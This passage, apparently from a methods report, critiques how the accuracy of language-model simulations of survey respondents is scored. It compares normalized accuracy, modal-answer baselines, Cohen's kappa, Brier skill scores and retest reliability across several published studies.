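The study also tested whether Big Five trait scores mean the same thing for people and their twins. For that, each question should reflect its trait about equally strongly in both groups, a condition called metric invariance. None of the comparisons between people and twins met it. More than half of the questions differed significantly, and the link between question and trait was often stronger in the twins. A person and her twin may therefore have the same extraversion score but different patterns of answers.

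The models predicted personality better when their input included relevant information. They did nearly as well with only the most relevant answers as with the full set, but much worse with demographics alone. Relevance may help explain why Park and colleagues found larger gains from personal information than Peng and colleagues did. A person's GSS answers predict her other GSS answers well, but her scores on personality and reasoning tests may be little help in predicting whether she would share a particular news story.

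Park and colleagues checked whether their own simulations also stayed close to the model's generic answers. When Opus 5.5 was given only demographic facts, it agreed with a version given no information about the person on 75% of GSS answers, and with the actual person on 61%. When it was given the interview and survey answers, these figures were 64% and 73%. Rich information made those simulations more individual, but the study also used a different model, and nobody has separated the effect of the model from that of the questions.

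### Why the ratios are not comparable

Interview simulations with Opus 5.5 have a normalized accuracy of 0.88 on the GSS, and the original digital twins have the same normalized accuracy on their 17 tasks. This does not mean they are equally good.

The biggest obstacle is the scoring rule, because Toubia and colleagues gave credit for near misses and the GSS scoring did not. The table below shows the effect on a single set of answers, comparing the interview simulations' Big Five questionnaire answers with the participants' own retest in four ways.

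| What the score measures | Simulation | Retest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same answer to each question | 40% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Closeness of the five trait scores, with partial credit | 86% | 93% | 0.93 |
| Correlation of trait scores within each person | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of trait scores across people | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The second row applies the Twin-2K-500 rule to the average errors that Park and colleagues report, and the last column divides the two figures before it. The simulator, the people and the questionnaire are the same in every row, yet the ratio ranges from 0.65 to 0.93. Some of the difference between the first two rows arises because trait scores average over several questions, which cancels part of the noise. Most of it probably comes from partial credit, which keeps both the simulator's score and the retest score from falling very low and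 so pushes their ratio towards 1.

The order of averaging also affects the result. In the third row, dividing the two averages gives 0.87, but Park and colleagues report 0.95 because they calculated a ratio for each person first. Someone with a very low retest correlation can have a very large ratio, and a few such people can shift the average. In the original paper, the normalized correlation for the Big Five averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 1.88. The order makes little difference for GSS accuracy because nobody's retest agreement is close to zero.

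The studies also differ in weighting. The first gives every GSS question equal weight, while Twin-2K-500 gives every task equal weight, so the single question about the vaccine affects the result as much as all 40 purchase decisions combined.

The studies also involved different kinds of prediction. The GSS includes many facts about people's lives, which a transcript often contains, and the simulations given survey answers had replies to closely related questions. The digital twins had to predict behavior in experiments from personality and ability tests. Even if the scoring were the same, a ratio of 0.88 might therefore be modest on the first task and impressive on the second. Dividing by retest agreement corrects only for how consistent people are, not for how much the input reveals about the answer.

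Peng and colleagues point out that their average correlation of 0.197 looks much worse than the correlations in the original paper by Park and colleagues, but that the two measure different things. If almost everybody scores higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulator that gives everyone the same typical profile will correlate well with each person's five personality scores, even though it does not distinguish between people. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the correlation across people for one outcome at a time.

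In the economic games, the choice between the two methods determines which simulation has the higher correlation. Within each person, across the five games, the correlation is 0.56 for the demographic simulation, 0.48 for the interview simulation, and 0.90 for the participants' own retest. Across people, within each game, the correlations are 0.04, 0.11, and 0.44, respectively.

However, the method of calculation does not explain the whole gap between the studies. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the interview simulations reach a correlation of 0.57 across people, compared with the digital twins' average of 0.197 on the new studies. The 0.57 is a latent correlation, which tends to be higher than an ordinary one, but the difference is probably too large for that to be the only reason. Compared with the twins' average, the simulations seem to have been better at distinguishing people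 on the GSS and worse on the games.

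## What dividing by retest agreement hides

A simulator that gave every participant the sample's most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of their GSS answers. Dividing by their retest agreement of 79.5% gives a normalized accuracy of 0.75, even though it uses no information about any individual. The best prompted simulation in the same study scores 0.92, so most of that score reflects what people in general tend to answer.

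### Scoring 0.75 without knowing anyone

Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone is 59.3% accurate. Park and colleagues report this modal-answer baseline in the main text of their revision. The baseline is high because people agree with one another on many questions, and dividing by retest agreement does not remove it.

A more informative calculation starts from the baseline instead of from zero. The share of the gap closed is the simulator's gain over a baseline, divided by the retest's gain over the same baseline. For the simulation built from interviews and survey answers, it is

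(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67.

| Predictor | Raw accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.44 | below the baseline |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts | 56.2% | 0.71 | below the baseline |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5, demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, interview | 65.6% | 0.82 | 31% |
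| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

(The last two columns follow from the averages in the first. Some published ratios are 0.01 higher.)

The GPT-4o interview simulations, the basis for the study's original headline, closed less than a third of the gap between the baseline and retest agreement. Demographic simulations with the same model did worse than the baseline, although their normalized accuracy of 0.71 sounds respectable. Even the shares in the last column may be too high, because the ceiling can lie above retest agreement.

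The effect can be extreme on single questions. One GSS question asks whether people would approve of a police officer striking a citizen who had said vulgar and obscene things. The GPT-4o interview simulations matched 94% of participants' answers. Participants repeated their own answers equally often, so the normalized accuracy was 1.0. But the correlation between simulated and real answers was −0.01. Nearly everyone disapproves, and the simulations were no help in identifying the exceptions.

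The baseline uses the most common answer to each question, which nobody knows for a new question until people have answered it. But baselines that need less information do almost as well. The most common answers in the public 2022 GSS, which other people had taken two years earlier, matched 56.3% of participants' answers on the 132 questions available for comparison. Participants' retest agreement on those questions was 78.8%, so the ratio is 0.71. Park and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 for 200 participants without giving it any information about them. Judging by their figures, it matched about 57% of those participants' second-round answers, which again gives a ratio of about 0.71. This method also works for questions that nobody has answered.

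Twin-2K-500 has a similar problem. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so even random guessing scored 59.17%. Dividing that by the retest accuracy of 81.72% gives 0.72. The twins scored 71.72%, which is 56% of the way from random guessing to the retest accuracy.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. In the later test of the same twins by Peng and colleagues, the full twins scored 0.748, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random guessing scored 0.629. Nobody measured people's retest accuracy on those new questions. If it was again about 0.817, the twins closed 63% of the gap between guessing and retest accuracy, but only 17% of the gap between the impersonal model and retest accuracy, which is the part that concerns knowledge of the individual.

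Numerical answers also need a carefully chosen baseline. On the economic games, Park and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and real choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample mean for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own retest gave 0.21. A model trained on other participants' choices, with only demographic facts about each person, reached 0.25. Its error was about two fifths of the way from the sample mean's to the retest's, even though it gave every participant the same answer in each game. The median, not the mean, is the single guess that minimizes this kind of error, so a model can beat the mean without distinguishing between people.

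### Averaging the ratios

For the simulation with both kinds of input, the published Big Five ratio is 1.00, although dividing the average correlations gives only 0.91. The supplement to the study implies that Park and colleagues calculated a ratio for each participant and then averaged the ratios. Two invented participants show how this differs from dividing the averages:

| | Simulator's correlation | Retest correlation | Ratio |
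|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Dividing the simulator's average by the retest average gives 0.92. Averaging Ana's and Ben's individual ratios gives 1.00, because Ben's low consistency raises his ratio enough to cancel the simulator's shortfall on Ana. If Ben's retest correlation were 0.10, his ratio would be 4.8 and the average would be 2.8. If his retest correlation were slightly negative, his ratio would be negative too, and predicting his answers better would lower the simulator's score.

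The published figures fit this explanation. Dividing a positive number by something less than 1 must make it larger, but several of the normalized values are smaller than the raw ones:

| Simulation and task | Raw correlation | Retest correlation | Ratio of the averages | Published normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey, Big Five | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts, Big Five | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
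| GPT-4o, survey answers, games | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, interview and survey, games | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

In the last two rows, normalizing reverses the order of the simulations, so the one built from survey answers has the higher raw correlation but the lower normalized one. Anyone choosing between them by the normalized value would be relying largely on chance variation among the participants with unusual retest correlations.

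Park and colleagues average the raw correlations after a standard transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which stretches the scale near 1 and so gives very high correlations more weight. About 12% of participants gave identical answers in both rounds of certain games. A correlation of exactly 1 has no finite z, so the researchers replace it with 0.999999, for which z is 7.25. The average retest correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a z of only 1.47. If everyone in that 12% had a correlation of exactly 1, they would contribute 0.87 of the 1.47, and the average correlation for everyone else would be about 0.6. This calculation uses rounded figures and is not a published result, but it suggests that a small group accounts for much of the apparent consistency on the games. The ratios cannot be averaged this way because a ratio above 1 has no z.

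Reporting the two averages side by side, as the revised paper does, avoids the problem with the ratios.

### The same answers, scored in other ways

The ratio also depends on whether the correlations are within each person or across people. On the economic games, the simulation with both kinds of input reaches half the retest correlation within each person (0.45 against 0.90) but a quarter of the retest correlation across people (0.11 against 0.44).

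As with personality profiles, a simulation can raise its within-person correlation by knowing the typical pattern, here which games draw larger amounts. The correlation across people is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how particular panelists differ. By that measure, the simulation was especially weak on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Its predictions correlated with participants' choices at 0.04, while participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.31.

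For questions with a few fixed answers, Cohen's kappa offers a similar check. It measures agreement beyond what the overall answer frequencies would produce by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose 80% of a panel's verdicts are "acceptable", and a simulator also answers "acceptable" 80% of the time. Even if its answers were unrelated to the panelists', the two would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of verdicts. If the simulator matches 80% of the verdicts and the panelists repeat 90% of their own on retest, the ratio of accuracies is 0.89. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are 0.375 and about 0.69, a ratio of only 0.55.

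Park and colleagues report kappa as well as accuracy for each group of GSS questions. Dividing both by the corresponding retest figures gives:

| Type of question | Interview and survey: accuracy ratio | Interview and survey: kappa ratio | Demographic facts: accuracy ratio | Demographic facts: kappa ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
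| Self-descriptions | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Facts and behaviors | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

(All simulations use Opus 5.5.)

On political questions, the simulation with both inputs has a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.41 and the retest has 0.56, so the ratio of simulation to retest falls from 0.91 for accuracy to 0.73 for kappa. The ratio falls much further for the demographic simulation on facts and behaviors, from about three quarters to about an eighth. Kappa also makes the social and moral questions look harder. They have the lowest ratio for the simulation with both inputs under either measure, and they are the closest of the four groups to the verdicts that a panel on AI behavior would give.

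### Lower standards for less consistent groups

If one group of panelists repeats its answers less often than another, dividing by retest agreement sets a lower standard for simulating that group. Park and colleagues compared accuracy across groups on the GSS, and calculated the gap between the group predicted best and the group predicted worst. They did the same for participants' own consistency:

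| Gap between groups, by | Demographic facts | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

(All figures are percentage points. The simulations use Opus 5.5.)

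Richer information reduced the gaps by education, income and ideology, but not those by religious attendance and race. In every row, the gap for the simulation with both inputs is about as large as the retest gap or smaller. The least accurately predicted groups were also the least consistent: people who had not finished high school, people with family incomes under $10,000 and, for the simulations that used interviews, political moderates.

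Normalizing can therefore make a real difference in accuracy disappear. Suppose the simulation matches 70% of answers from moderates and 75.2% from the group it predicts best, and that these groups repeat 76.5% and 81.7% of their answers. Both normalized accuracies are then about 0.92. These percentages are invented, but both gaps are the published 5.2 points. For income, the retest gap is larger than the accuracy gap, so the poorest participants might have the highest normalized accuracy even though the simulation got more of their answers wrong.

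The case for this allowance is reasonable. If moderates answer less consistently, no simulator can be expected to match their answers as often, and a developer who blamed the model for the whole gap might spend money on a problem they cannot fix. Park and colleagues use this reasoning when they point out that the remaining gaps are no larger than the differences in people's own consistency.

Dividing by retest agreement doesn't change how often the simulation misreports people's answers. A company that replaces panelists' verdicts with simulated ones will misreport five more answers per hundred from moderates than from the best-predicted group, whatever the cause. Low consistency can also have causes the company could fix, such as a question that some participants found hard to understand. The raw gap is useful for finding whose views the simulation misrepresents, and the retest gap for judging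 whether a better model could help.

The education gaps of 2.7 and 3.5 points are uncertain. Only about 24 participants had not finished high school, and when Park and colleagues shuffled the education labels at random, gaps that large were not unusual. The gaps by income and ideology were larger than shuffling would normally produce.

The ratio also leaves out the participants who never returned for the second round, although the simulations predicted their answers less accurately.

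### Misses on answers that people repeated

Two simulators can have the same normalized accuracy and make very different mistakes. Suppose a panelist answers 100 yes/no questions twice and repeats her first answer on 80 of them. One simulator matches 60 of the 80 repeated answers and 10 of the 20 first answers that she later changed. Another matches 66 of the repeated answers and 4 of the others. Both match 70 of her first answers, so both have a normalized accuracy of 70/80, or 0.875. But the first simulator misses 20 of the repeated answers and the second misses only 14, so the second is the better guide to her lasting views. The second would also match 82 of her answers from the second round, compared with 70 for the first, because a yes/no prediction that misses an answer she later changed must match the new one.

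The same reasoning gives some idea of where the best prompted simulation went wrong on the GSS. It matched 72.8% of first-round answers and 70.7% of second-round answers, and participants gave the same answer both times to 79.5% of the questions. Let x be the share of all answers that participants repeated and the simulation matched. The remaining matches, 72.8 − x in the first round and 70.7 − x in the second, must fall on the 20.5% of questions where the answer changed, and one prediction cannot match two different answers. So

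(72.8 − x) + (70.7 − x) ≤ 20.5,

which means that x is at least 61.5. It cannot be more than 70.7. The simulation therefore missed between 8.8 and 18 points' worth of repeated answers, out of 27.2 points of misses in all. Somewhere between a third and two thirds of its errors were on answers that people gave twice.

That range follows from the published averages, with no assumption about why people change their answers. It does not show that a better model could have avoided all the errors on repeated answers, because a repeated answer isn't always firm, and even someone who flips a coin each time will repeat her answer half the time. But the range is much narrower than the one implied by the two figures behind the normalized accuracy of 0.92, which would allow anywhere from a quarter to all of the errors to be on repeated answers.

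Park and colleagues measured how often each simulation agreed with the person and how often it agreed with a demographic simulation's prediction for that person. The simulation with both inputs agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 percentage points over all answers and by 7.6 points on answers the person gave in both rounds. The interview simulation agreed more often with the demographic prediction over all answers, by about 3 points, but more often with the person on repeated answers, by 1.5 points. Some of what looks like stereotyping in these simulations is therefore noise in the answers used to test them. Simulations built from people's short self-descriptions agreed more often with the demographic prediction in both cases.

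They also sorted 121 of the questions by how much people's underlying views on them change over two years, using Hout and Hastings's estimates. The ratio of simulated accuracy to retest agreement was 0.92 for the least stable third, 0.87 for the middle third and 0.91 for the most stable. They conclude that the simulation is proportionately about as accurate on all three. This is useful evidence that the overall ratio does not come from one kind of topic, but it compares questions, so it does not show whose answers the simulation missed on each question.

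### Noise from the same day

Some of a simulator's accuracy can come from noise that a person's first-round answers share, such as the effect of that day's mood. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against second-round answers rather than first-round ones, accuracy fell most for the simulations that had seen the person's other first-round survey answers. It fell by 2.1 percentage points for the simulation with interviews and survey answers, 1.6 for survey answers alone, 0.9 for interviews alone, 0.2 for self-descriptions and 0.1 for demographic facts. If each answer were an independent draw from fixed answer probabilities, these scores should have changed only by chance.

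Scoring against second-round answers changes some conclusions about which information is worth collecting. Interviews and survey answers were equally useful for predicting first-round answers, but interviews were better for predicting second-round answers by 0.85 points, a small but statistically clear lead. Adding survey answers to the interview improved the score by 3.3 points against first-round answers and 2.2 against second-round answers, so about a third of the apparent benefit did not last two weeks. The share of the gap closed by the combined simulation falls from 67% to about 56%, assuming the most common answer does equally well in both rounds.

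Park and colleagues say that the simulations stay in the same order, which is correct if the near-tie between interviews and surveys counts as an order. A company reusing a simulated panelist months later should go by the second-round score. That score is not the right one for a company that wants to shorten a questionnaire by predicting the last answers from the earlier ones, since it would be right to use anything it learns from that day's answers.

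The same issue can arise with the digital twins, because Toubia and colleagues gave the 17 test tasks in the same three rounds as the questions that supplied the twins' input. They used the task answers from those rounds as the ground truth. Their fourth round repeated all the tasks, so other researchers can run the same check on the public dataset.

### Simulations that are steadier than people

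A simulator with a normalized accuracy of 1.0 can still differ greatly from the person in how often it changes its answers. Park and colleagues ran the Opus 5.5 simulations of 200 participants twice. On the GSS, the simulations gave the same answer both times on 95% to 96% of questions, while the same people repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks. The figures were 91% to 92% for the simulations and 58% for the people on individual personality questions, and 87% to 89% and 53% in the economic games.

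Giving the same answer each time does not make a simulation worse at prediction, since the best predictor never imitates a person's wavering. But a developer cannot tell which verdicts are borderline for a panelist by asking her simulation the same question twice. GPT-4o agreed with itself 79% of the time, close to the 81% for the people it was simulating, but it may have wavered on different questions.

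The steadiness of simulated answers becomes a problem when researchers treat them as a sample of real ones. When the simulation had both inputs, its answers varied 0.87 times as much across people as real answers did, and correlations between pairs of questions were 1.74 times as strong. Part of this is normal for any method that predicts one answer per person. Answers from the decision trees in the same study varied 0.85 times as much as participants' answers, and their correlations were 1.45 times as strong. The rest seems to come from the language model.

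The practical consequences are clearest in the experiments. In one, about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, learning that the switch was intentional had about twice as large an effect on the simulated participants as on the real ones. A researcher who planned the study from the simulated results would recruit 25 people per condition but would need 94 for the effect found among real participants. Across the five experiments, this simulation typically overstated effects nearly fivefold. In the four with a clear human effect, a little over a third of the overstatement arose because simulated responses varied less within each condition than real ones. The simulation's normalized accuracy on the GSS, 0.92, is unaffected by these errors.

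Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found similar problems in a very different setting when they audited synthetic respondents in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They used questionnaires from 263 employees in Lithuania about attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance. They gave 37 language models profiles of real employees and had the models answer the same 68 questions. They compared the simulated and real samples on six properties, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between them, and combined the results into a single similarity score.

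The best model scored 0.81 and real answers from the same 100 people scored 0.89, so dividing the first by the second would give a high normalized score of 0.91. But a Gaussian copula scored 0.82, which would be 0.92 after the same division. This statistical method generates artificial respondents with the same answer frequencies and correlations as a set of real ones. It uses no language model, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it only to people outside the 100, so it had no information about those individuals. It did have the advantage of learning from real answers to the same questions, as the decision trees did on the GSS.

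Each simulated employee's answers also varied too little. Within one questionnaire, they had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. Given a real and a simulated questionnaire, a simple classifier could typically identify which was which 99% of the time. The models still got the direction of many relationships right, and changing an employee's role in the profile moved the answers by about as much as real employees in different roles differ.

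The audit measures how well a simulated sample resembles a real one, not how often a model matches a particular person, and its human benchmarks do not come from asking people twice. Its results therefore cannot be converted into normalized accuracies, but they do show that plausible answers can mislead further analysis. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained statistical models on the simulated employees and used them to predict outcomes for real ones. These models did worse than predicting the average for everyone, while models trained on real employees explained 28% of the variation on average. Neither instructing the language models to avoid the known biases nor showing them real people's answers as examples closed the gap between simulated and real samples.

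## Scores that say more than normalized accuracy

If a simulator gives a probability for each option instead of a single answer, asking respondents the same questions twice is enough to determine the best expected score. For accuracy, it only places the ceiling between 79.5% and 89.2% on the GSS, because the ceiling depends on whether a few people waver a lot or many people waver a little. That difference doesn't affect the best expected score for probability forecasts.

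### Forecasting chances instead of answers

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the forecast chance and the outcome, which is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. Suppose a simulator gives a 70% chance that a panelist will call a reply acceptable and a 30% chance that she will call it unacceptable. The score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if she calls it acceptable and 0.98 if she calls it unacceptable. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2, for a forecast that was certain and wrong.

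Assume again that each answer is an independent draw from a person's fixed answer probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on. If the simulator forecasts q₁, q₂ and so on, its expected score is

expected Brier score = Σ(q − p)² + (1 − Σp²).

The first term is zero when the forecast equals the person's true probabilities, so a simulator does best by stating those probabilities. It cannot reduce the second term. Since Σp² is the person's retest agreement, the lowest expected Brier score is the share of answers that people change on retest. This result is derived from the probability model, as are the later ones unless a source is named.

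The coin-flip and equal-noise panels show why two rounds suffice. Panelists on both repeat 79.5% of their answers, but the panels' accuracy ceilings are nine points apart. On the coin-flip panel, a perfect forecaster scores 0 for the 59% of people with fixed answers and 0.5 for the rest, an average of 0.205. On the equal-noise panel, the forecaster's expected score is 0.205 for every person.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since some questions are easier than others. The Brier skill score measures how much a forecast reduces the error of always forecasting the sample's answer frequencies, f₁, f₂ and so on. That baseline has an expected score of 1 − Σf². If A is average retest agreement on a question, the highest possible skill is therefore

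1 − (1 − A)/(1 − Σf²) = (A − Σf²)/(1 − Σf²).

When the answer frequencies are the same in both rounds, Σf² is the agreement expected by chance, and the formula becomes Cohen's kappa for the retest. For the panel in the earlier kappa example, no simulator can have an expected skill above 0.69.

### How much of the possible skill the simulations reach

Park and colleagues had the Opus 5.5 simulations of 200 participants state a probability for every answer option on the GSS. They also report retest kappas for four groups of questions, with an average of about 0.60 over the 150 questions.

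| Forecast | Brier skill score | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.03 | 5% |
| Interview | 0.21 | 35% |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.28 | 47% |
| Perfect knowledge of answer probabilities | 0.60 | 100% |

(The last row and the last column are derived from the average retest kappa.)

The best simulation therefore achieves about half of the skill that people's inconsistency allows, although its normalized accuracy is 0.92. The two figures differ mostly because skill is measured from a baseline that already uses the sample's answers. Skill also rises with the square of the correlation between forecasts and answers, and equals that square when the question is yes/no and the forecast is well calibrated. The figure of about half is close to the earlier estimate, from correlations on ordered questions, that this simulation accounts for about 55% of the lasting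 differences between people.

A panelist's own earlier answer is another benchmark. A forecast that she will certainly repeat it is penalized 2 points whenever she changes her answer, and its skill is 2 × kappa − 1, or about 0.20. The interview simulation does about as well. A more cautious forecast gives her earlier answer a weight equal to kappa and the sample's answer frequencies the remaining weight. Its skill is kappa squared, or about 0.36, which none of the simulations reached. So a panelist's answer to the same question two weeks earlier predicts her answer better than a two-hour interview and the rest of her questionnaire combined. These two benchmarks require only that the answer frequencies stay the same between rounds.

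The simulations' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when a simulation gave an option a 30% chance, people chose it about 30% of the time. The demographic simulation was the best calibrated of the three, yet its forecasts were barely more informative than the sample's frequencies. A forecaster can easily be well calibrated if it gives nearly the same probabilities for everyone, so a report on a simulator should also give its skill.

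Stated probabilities may also reveal borderline verdicts, which repeated runs of such consistent simulations seldom do. A stated chance of 55%, for example, would suggest that a verdict is borderline. But good calibration over all answers doesn't prove that the simulator can identify which questions are borderline for a particular person. To check that, a team would need several answers from that person to the same question.

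The figure of one half is approximate, partly because the skill scores come from 200 people and the kappas from all 1,052. The published components of the score also imply a baseline error of about 0.15, which suggests that Park and colleagues averaged errors over answer options instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't change skill on a single question, because the number of options cancels. It could change how much weight each question gets when questions are combined, but with roughly three options per question, pooling the errors also gives a ceiling near 0.6.

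Memory could matter more. If participants had remembered and repeated a fifth of their first answers, the kappa for fresh answers would be 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the best simulation would reach 56% of the possible skill. However, the simulation's input included survey answers from the same day as the answers it was forecasting, which probably raised its skill a little.

### Models designed to return probabilities

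Providers use the term "decision model" for a newer kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale and generates no text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 of them on the Lithuanian workplace survey from their earlier audit. Each model received eleven facts about an employee, such as age, education, position and organization size, and forecast that person's answers to 68 questions. Running all 14 models on 100 employees cost $1.27.

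They scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered scales. At each point on the scale, it compares the forecast probability of an answer at or below that point with whether the person's answer was at or below it. A forecast of 4 therefore gets a smaller penalty than a forecast of 1 when the answer is 5. Like the Brier score, it rewards forecasters for stating the true probabilities.

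Every model did worse than a forecast that used only the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees, with errors 6% to 55% larger (median 20%). Most of this loss came from the models' average forecasts, which differed from how employees answered overall, rather than from errors about individuals. The models could partly predict who would give higher answers, and they ranked people about as well as a regression that used the same profile and was trained on the other employees. But they exaggerated the differences between people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mixed each forecast with the other employees' frequencies, giving the model a weight of 5% to 25%, the results ranged from 0.5% worse than the frequencies alone to 0.9% better.

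The regression itself improved on the frequencies by only 1.0%. The profile evidently contains very little about how a person answers these questions, and better probabilities cannot make up for that. Demographic simulations on the GSS had a similar skill of 0.03, though the surveys, models and scoring rules differ.

Ordinary language models did worse still. Each of 31 models had answered 20 times for the same 30 people, and the researchers used the frequency of each answer as a forecast. The errors were 41% to 104% larger than with the other employees' frequencies. The repeated answers were much too similar, so running a simulator many times may not give a team reliable probabilities.

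Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend comparing probability forecasts with other respondents' answer frequencies, the model's own average forecast and a recalibrated version of the forecasts. They add that their results do not show how far the models are from the best possible forecast. Retesting respondents would show this, because under the probability model used here, the lowest expected ranked probability score is half the average distance between a person's two answers, as a fraction of the scale. That distance averaged 16% on the sacrificial dilemmas, so the lowest expected score would be 0.08.

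### Asking the same person more than twice

Instead of allowing for the noise in a panelist's answers, a team can reduce it by asking her several times and averaging. If R is the reliability of one answer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k answers:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The formula works because averaging k ratings divides the variance of the noise by k but leaves the lasting differences between people unchanged. In the dilemma experiment, ratings from the first two rounds correlated at 0.66. If people's views stayed the same between rounds, this is the reliability of one rating, and averaging three ratings would raise it to 1.98/2.32, or 0.85.

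| Times asked | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation for a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

(The last column is the square root of the one before it.)

The gains shrink quickly, and a panelist who remembers and repeats her first rating makes the average look more reliable than it is.

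Keeping only the majority of three yes/no verdicts can make the target easier to predict, but the benefit varies between panels. For a rater who prefers one reply 75% of the time, the majority matches her usual preference 84% of the time. On the equal-noise panel, the accuracy ceiling rises from 88% for a single answer to 96% for the majority of three. On the coin-flip panel it stays at 79.5%, because the majority of three coin flips is itself a coin flip. Averaging the three verdicts preserves the difference between two "acceptable" verdicts and three, which the majority discards.

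Each extra round costs about as much as the first retest, and if the aim is to estimate a simulator's average accuracy, that money is usually better spent on new questions. Extra rounds are more useful when a small set of verdicts matters a lot, such as when a company will use them to choose between simulators or to train one.

Asking a question in different words can remove a kind of error that repeating it leaves in place. If a panelist always reads "harmful" more strictly than other people do, she may give the same answer every time and so have high retest agreement, even though that answer partly reflects her reading of one word. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many survey questions about the same broad issue and found that people's positions were much more stable than their answers to single questions suggested. Like Achen, they concluded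 that much of the apparent wavering was measurement error.

The Spearman-Brown formula also applies when the question is worded differently each time, with R as the typical correlation between the answers. This correlation will usually be lower than when the same wording is repeated. If it were 0.50, three wordings would give a reliability of 0.75. The average would also measure a broader attitude rather than a reaction to one sentence. That helps a developer who wants to know how much caution a panelist expects from a chatbot on medical questions, but it is a disadvantage when the developer must decide whether to allow a particular reply.

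### Scoring only the answers people repeat

An evaluator can also drop every answer that a person changed and score the simulator on the rest. This removes much of the noise from the test, as it did in the earlier comparison of simulations with demographic stereotypes. Frequent misses are then a clearer sign of simulator error.

The remaining answers, which respondents repeated on retest, are easier to predict, though not all of them are firm. Someone who gives one answer 75% of the time and the other 25% gives her usual answer in 90% of the cases where she repeats herself, so the ceiling for predicting her rises from 75% to 90% when only those cases are scored. Dividing by retest agreement cannot correct for this, because keeping only repeated answers makes that agreement 100%.

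Keeping only repeated answers also removes a larger share of minority verdicts than of majority ones. Suppose 80% of verdicts on a reply are "acceptable" in each round and the retest kappa is 0.6. Panelists then repeat 92% of their "acceptable" verdicts but only 68% of their "unacceptable" ones, so the selection discards nearly a third of the objections. A developer who mainly wants to know who objects needs those verdicts most. The selection also raises the accuracy of a simulator that always predicts "acceptable" from 80% to 84%, although the simulator hasn't changed. Reports should therefore give the score on repeated answers beside the score on all answers, and include the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer on the repeated subset.

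### Simulating the wavering itself

A researcher may need simulated panelists who change their answers about as often as real ones, for example to test a questionnaire or to rehearse a survey that follows people over time. A good predictor is unsuitable for this because it always gives the most likely answer.

Three agreement rates are enough to score a simulator as a copy. If it draws its answers from probabilities q, it matches the person with probability Σpq and repeats itself with probability Σq². Therefore

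Σ(p − q)² = retest agreement + simulator's agreement with itself − 2 × raw accuracy.

The result measures how far the simulator's answer probabilities are from the person's, and a perfect copy scores zero. For the 200 participants whose simulations Park and colleagues ran twice, people repeated 80% of their GSS answers, the simulation with both kinds of input repeated 95% of its own, and it matched 73% of theirs, which gives 0.80 + 0.95 − 2 × 0.73 = 0.29. Drawing answers at random from the sample's frequencies would score about 0.3, so this simulation reproduces people's inconsistency barely better than random draws would, although it predicts their answers far better. The probabilities it states are much closer to people's, scoring about 0.16 by the same rough arithmetic.

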